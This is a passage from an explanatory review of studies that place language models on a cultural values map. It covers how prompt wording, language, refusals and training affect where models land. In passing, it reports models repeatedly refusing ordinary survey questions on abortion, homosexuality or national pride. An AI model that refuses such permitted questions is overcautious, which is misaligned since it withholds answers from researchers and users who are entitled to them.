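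These results are compatible. Liu and colleagues tested whether the local language brings a model closer to a country than English does, while Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether the model then ends up closer to that country than to the United States. Prompting a model in Dutch could move it toward the Netherlands but still leave it closer to the United States. The type of question may also matter. Liu and colleagues asked for estimates of opinion, which test knowledge, whereas Vicario and colleagues asked a model for its own judgments and found that the local language did not reliably bring those judgments closer to local opinion.

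Noise makes small language effects hard to detect, so a difference of a point or two between Arabic and English is weak evidence of one. Rystrøm and colleagues measured consistency by correlating repeated sets of answers to the same topics. Repeated samples of real survey respondents correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country, and the models were less consistent in every language. A model's consistency also predicted its match with local opinion better than its language skills did.

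### What each team claimed

Tao and colleagues note that ten similar wordings do not fully test how much the prompt matters. In the published article, they add that OpenAI's secrecy about its models makes the results hard to explain and, eventually, hard to reproduce. Despite their caution about ordinary use, they also suggest that GPT's lean toward self-expression could lead people who write emails with it to express more trust, or more support for gender equality, than they intended. Their study did not test this prediction.

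AlKhamissi and colleagues instead treat the match between a model's answers and people's as a proxy for the model's knowledge of a culture. This suits their method better, since a model imitating a described person is using knowledge rather than giving its own opinion. But a test of knowledge needs a standard for a good result, and theirs has none. They also prefer to speak of cultural "trends" rather than bias, because a lean toward one population's views is not necessarily harmful or a stereotype, yet they title their main comparison "Anglocentric Bias in LLMs".

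The two studies can't be compared directly on Egypt, because Tao and colleagues had to leave it off their map. At least one of the ten questions had no valid Egyptian answers. Daryani and colleagues kept Egypt by scoring it on the remaining questions, which excluded those on the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality. Jordan is the closest substitute on Tao and colleagues' map. GPT-4o's success with Jordan doesn't contradict the low Egyptian scores that AlKhamissi and colleagues found, because GPT-4o had to match a country's average, while their models had to predict individual people's answers, which is much harder.

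## Whether the positions hold for other models, other wordings and other tasks

Companies have replaced most of the models in the 2023 and 2024 studies, and newer ones could answer differently. In June 2026 The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 of the most capable models then available. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) excerpts the article and describes the map. Most models fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter, generally further out than the countries there. The exception was xAI's Grok, which scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country.

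A model can land beyond every country, as GPT did in Atari and colleagues' study, simply because national averages are less extreme than individual answers. The direction of a model's lean is therefore more informative than its distance from the nearest country.

The Economist also gave the models questions from a poll of American voters. Grok's answers were closer to the centre than other models' on economic matters but just as liberal on social ones. So the same model can look traditional on one questionnaire and socially liberal on another.

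### How far a change of wording moves a model

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how far twelve models move on the map when the questions are asked differently. They used the ten map questions in English. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and the other nine were small models with downloadable weights.

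They wrote 30 versions of the opening instruction by combining ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with three tones. The standard tone copied Tao and colleagues' wording. The friendly one added phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told the model to answer "directly and decisively". Separately, they repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. For each model and question, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

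ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 wordings. The "signal", σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. On the post-materialism index, for example, GPT-4o's ratio was (0.42 + 1.14) / 0.67, or about 2.3. Nguyen and Ahmad treat any ratio above 1 as a failure, because the noise then exceeds the differences between models.

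| Model | Self-expression axis | Secular axis | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
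| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | no position | no position | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | no position | no position | 4 of 9 |

Of the 117 usable pairs of model and question, 49 (42 percent) had a ratio above 1, and 14 had a ratio above 2. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11.

All ten models with a position were in the self-expressive half under the standard tone. The friendly and combative tones moved the models, on average, further toward self-expression and secular values. Mistral's largest shift was too small to take it out of the self-expressive half, even if it had gone straight toward survival values. However, four of the ten models fell on the traditional side of the secular axis. Nguyen and Ahmad say they replicated the Western bias, but their data support a lean toward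 self-expression much better than a resemblance to secular northern Europe.

### What the ratio can and can't show

The ratio compares noise with the spread between models, so it shows whether the survey can be used to distinguish between models. Claims of Western bias depend on the distance between models and countries, which the formula leaves out. Suppose twelve models all gave nearly the same answers as Swedes, varying slightly with the wording. The spread between models would be close to zero, so the ratio would be very large, but there would still be strong evidence that the models answered like Swedes. A high ratio is a good reason not to rank GPT-4o against Yi-6B, but it doesn't refute the finding that both lean the same way.

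The ratio also overstates the noise somewhat because it simply adds the sources of variation. Independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's ratio for happiness was 1.26 by the published formula but would be about 0.93 by the square-root formula. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their version is an upper bound. They also left random sampling on while varying the wording for the two OpenAI models, so σ_prompt already includes some sampling noise, which is counted again in σ_seed. But they had no seed to vary for Claude and recorded its sampling noise as zero, which may make Claude look steadier than it is.

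Nguyen and Ahmad's map units may not match those of Tao and colleagues either. Tao and colleagues ran the principal component analysis on individual respondents, while Nguyen and Ahmad ran it on the averages of 88 countries and then applied the same rescaling formulas. National averages vary much less than individual answers. If they varied half as much on abortion, an answer two standard deviations above average by the first method would be four above by the second. This could inflate the models' coordinates, including GPT-4o-mini's 6.05. The similarity between GPT-4o's positions in the two studies, which Nguyen and Ahmad present as a replication, could therefore be partly a coincidence. The shift of 2.41 units is still large on their own map, because they placed the countries by the same method.

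### Refusals as missing data

Two models have no position because they refused to answer some questions. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT-7B gave no usable answer on national pride under any of them. Nguyen and Ahmad left these answers blank, because counting a constant refusal as a constant answer would make the models that refuse most look the most reliable. Models tend to refuse the sensitive questions that best separate one society from another, so the gaps aren't random, and a study that drops the refusals describes only the models that answer.

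A model's willingness to answer also depends on how the prompt is framed. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 survey items, five times each. The model refused 14.9 percent of the time when the prompt told it that it was completing a survey and should pick the option closest to its view, and 44.4 percent of the time without that instruction. Its answers to the 33 items it answered both ways correlated at .98, so the instruction barely changed the answers it was already willing to give. The correlation can't show whether its answers to the remaining items reflect anything more than the instruction to choose.

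Rewording a question to avoid refusals can cause other problems. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT had refused to answer the survey's own wording. The median ratio for that question was 1.45, and it fell to 0.95 when they went back to asking how important God is.

### Reordered options, other subjects and named countries

Nguyen and Ahmad's panel consisted mostly of small models, but larger ones are sensitive to format too. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, though they didn't use the cultural map. Their first test used 180 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center polls, all with four ordered options. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with the text of an option instead of its number.

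Neither change affects what the question means, but both changed the models' answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. That benchmark is low, because moving one step on a four-option question changes the score by 0.33. Still, a difference between two countries is small compared with the smallest change a model can make when it must pick one option, and a study that uses only one format can't distinguish such a difference from an effect of the format.

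Khan and colleagues next tested extrapolation, meaning whether a culture's position on some subjects predicts its position on others. They used Geert Hofstede's survey, whose 24 questions score countries on six dimensions such as individualism. They divided 65 countries equally among the five models and told each model to answer as people from its countries would. They grouped the countries by similarity, first on all six dimensions and then on every smaller set of dimensions. Groupings based on few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance.

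Real national scores gave much the same result, so this looks more like a limit of cultural dimensions in general than a defect of the models. The design also doesn't separate the effects of country and model, since a group might form because one model answered for all its members. But the warning still applies to the map, which summarizes a society in ten questions, and Grok's two different placements are consistent with it.

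In the third test, the researchers tried to steer the models by telling them to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, with a prompt adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human results as the countries were from one another. When software optimized the prompt using half the questions and their human answers, the ratio fell to 1.94. In both cases, another country's results would on average have been a better guide to a country's answers than a model imitating that country.

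This seems to contradict Daryani and colleagues, whose models placed named countries fairly accurately. The results may differ because those models estimated the spread of opinion, while Khan and colleagues' models had to pick a single option. Khan and colleagues caution that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

### Where the lean comes from

If American developers put their own values into their models, models made elsewhere should answer differently. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey. The comparison used 19 items on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are justifiable, and each model answered them 20 times. The similarity score compares which actions a person and a model rate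 above or below their own average, so a habit of giving high ratings doesn't affect it.

Both American and Chinese models were closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones, by about 0.30 on a measure that runs from −1 to 1. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or assigning the model a Chinese nationality narrowed it slightly. By contrast, the average Chinese ratings were closer to individual Chinese respondents than to Americans, so the 19 items can detect a Chinese pattern when there is one. The items that contributed most to the gap were homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits one is not entitled to.

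This result is also limited because the main comparison leaves out five models, including GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, that refused some items every time. A model whose answers are closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people may still be closer to people in other countries. In Pourdavood's study, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (.86) and the Netherlands (.85), and the United States came fourteenth of 89 countries (.77).

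Haslett and colleagues offer three explanations for the models' shared lean, which they call speculation. Any of the three could produce it, and the study can't separate them. Chinese companies may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones. About half the text on the web is in English. Developers everywhere also train models to be "harmless", which may carry a liberal idea of harm.

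The Arabic-tuned AceGPT is a weak test of how training text affects a model's position, because it began as a mostly English model, answered in English and refused too many questions to be given a position. Nguyen and Ahmad still use it as a test. They say that Tao and colleagues attributed the Western lean to training data, and imply that Arabic text should have moved the model toward Arab countries, but Tao and colleagues listed training data as only one of three possible causes. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer on national pride with the midpoint of the scale, the model landed nearest to East Asian and Eastern European countries, but they don't endorse that result. The three Qwen models are more informative. One Chinese company made them all, yet they differ by more than four units on the secular axis, so the developer's country can't determine a model's position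 by itself.

The clearest sign that training text affects a model's answers comes from Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. In The Economist's test, it rated God as extremely important, called itself "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain" and favoured law and order more than any frontier model did. These answers are hard to explain without the training text, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because Talkie surely differs from frontier models in other ways.

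The Economist also cites work by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 and other models politically charged questions in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. Because the same model answered in every language, differences between developers can't explain the pattern.

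Later training may also matter. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles that the model uses to evaluate and revise its own answers. Pourdavood argues that principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response push answers to the end of the scale. On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. Some of these results were inevitable, however. The question about whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours had two options, coded 1 and 2, and the national averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have put a single respondent outside the range.

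The study can't isolate the constitution's effect because it compared Claude only with a smaller Claude model that Anthropic had trained in the same way. Models trained without the constitution also give extreme answers. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B all rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 under every wording that produced a usable answer.

### Survey answers, advice and choices

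People rarely ask a chatbot to rate abortion from 1 to 10, so Pourdavood rewrote each of the 55 items as a request for advice. The item on homosexuality, for example, became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated the view implied by each reply on the survey's scale. A human coder checked 40 of the replies and differed from the model's ratings by less than 0.2 points on average.

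Starting the request with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of twelve countries hardly changed the advice. The average shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and no country's shift was statistically significant. This is compatible with the large effects of cultural prompting in Tao and colleagues' study, because someone who mentions living in Egypt is not asking the model to imitate an Egyptian. But it does suggest that a model's ability to report local opinion has little influence on the advice it gives. Advice is an imperfect measure of values, though, since a person who thinks homosexuality is wrong might still tell a father to support his gay son.

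*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) replaced the ten map questions with choices between two courses of action. In one scenario, a company is considering whether to swap religious holidays for elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash draft the scenarios, kept 600 about families, workplaces and legal matters, and used half of them for testing. They tested three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They compared the probabilities each model gave to "A" and "B" as its next word, rather than reading a written answer. A score of 1 meant all the probability went to the secular or self-expressive option, and 0 meant it all went to the other.

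All three models clustered toward the secular, self-expressive corner of the map when asked the survey questions directly, and they moved further that way in the scenarios. With no country named, their choices in the scenarios put them 1.7 to 2.1 units from Denmark, 2.5 to 3.7 from India and 2.7 to 3.9 from Mexico. Part of the difference between the two methods came from evasive answers to the direct questions. About 40 percent of Qwen's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10, and Llama refused 30 percent of the questions when its prompt described a national persona in detail.

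Dang and colleagues regard the scenarios as closer to the models' underlying preferences, but a forced choice can also create a preference. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save lives in one country or another, it favoured some countries if it had to choose but took a neutral option every time one was offered. A model that answers 5 out of 10 may be avoiding the question, or it may have no leaning that a scenario could reveal.

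The scenario study also tested whether a model's answers are related to each other in the same way as people's, an assumption behind every placement on the map. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to push their choices along one axis, the choices moved 72 to 81 percent as far along the other. Some linkage is expected, since the two axes correlate at .47 among countries. But the two figures can't be compared directly, because one is a ratio of movements and the other is a correlation.

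To test whether the scenarios measure the same values as the survey, the team gave both to 65 people in Vietnam, with three scenarios for each survey question. They report a statistically significant relationship for six of the ten subjects. The strongest correlations were for the importance of God (.65), respect for authority (.58) and homosexuality (.57). But the correlation for trust was −.30, which suggests that people who reported more trust tended to choose the less trusting option. Happiness, petitions, national pride and post-materialism showed no reliable relationship. The researchers explain that some scenarios covered a broader subject than the question they replaced, as when a question about happiness became a choice between happiness and duty. Since people's survey answers predicted their matching choices on only about half the subjects, a difference between a model's survey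 answers and its choices may only mean that the survey and the scenarios measure different things.
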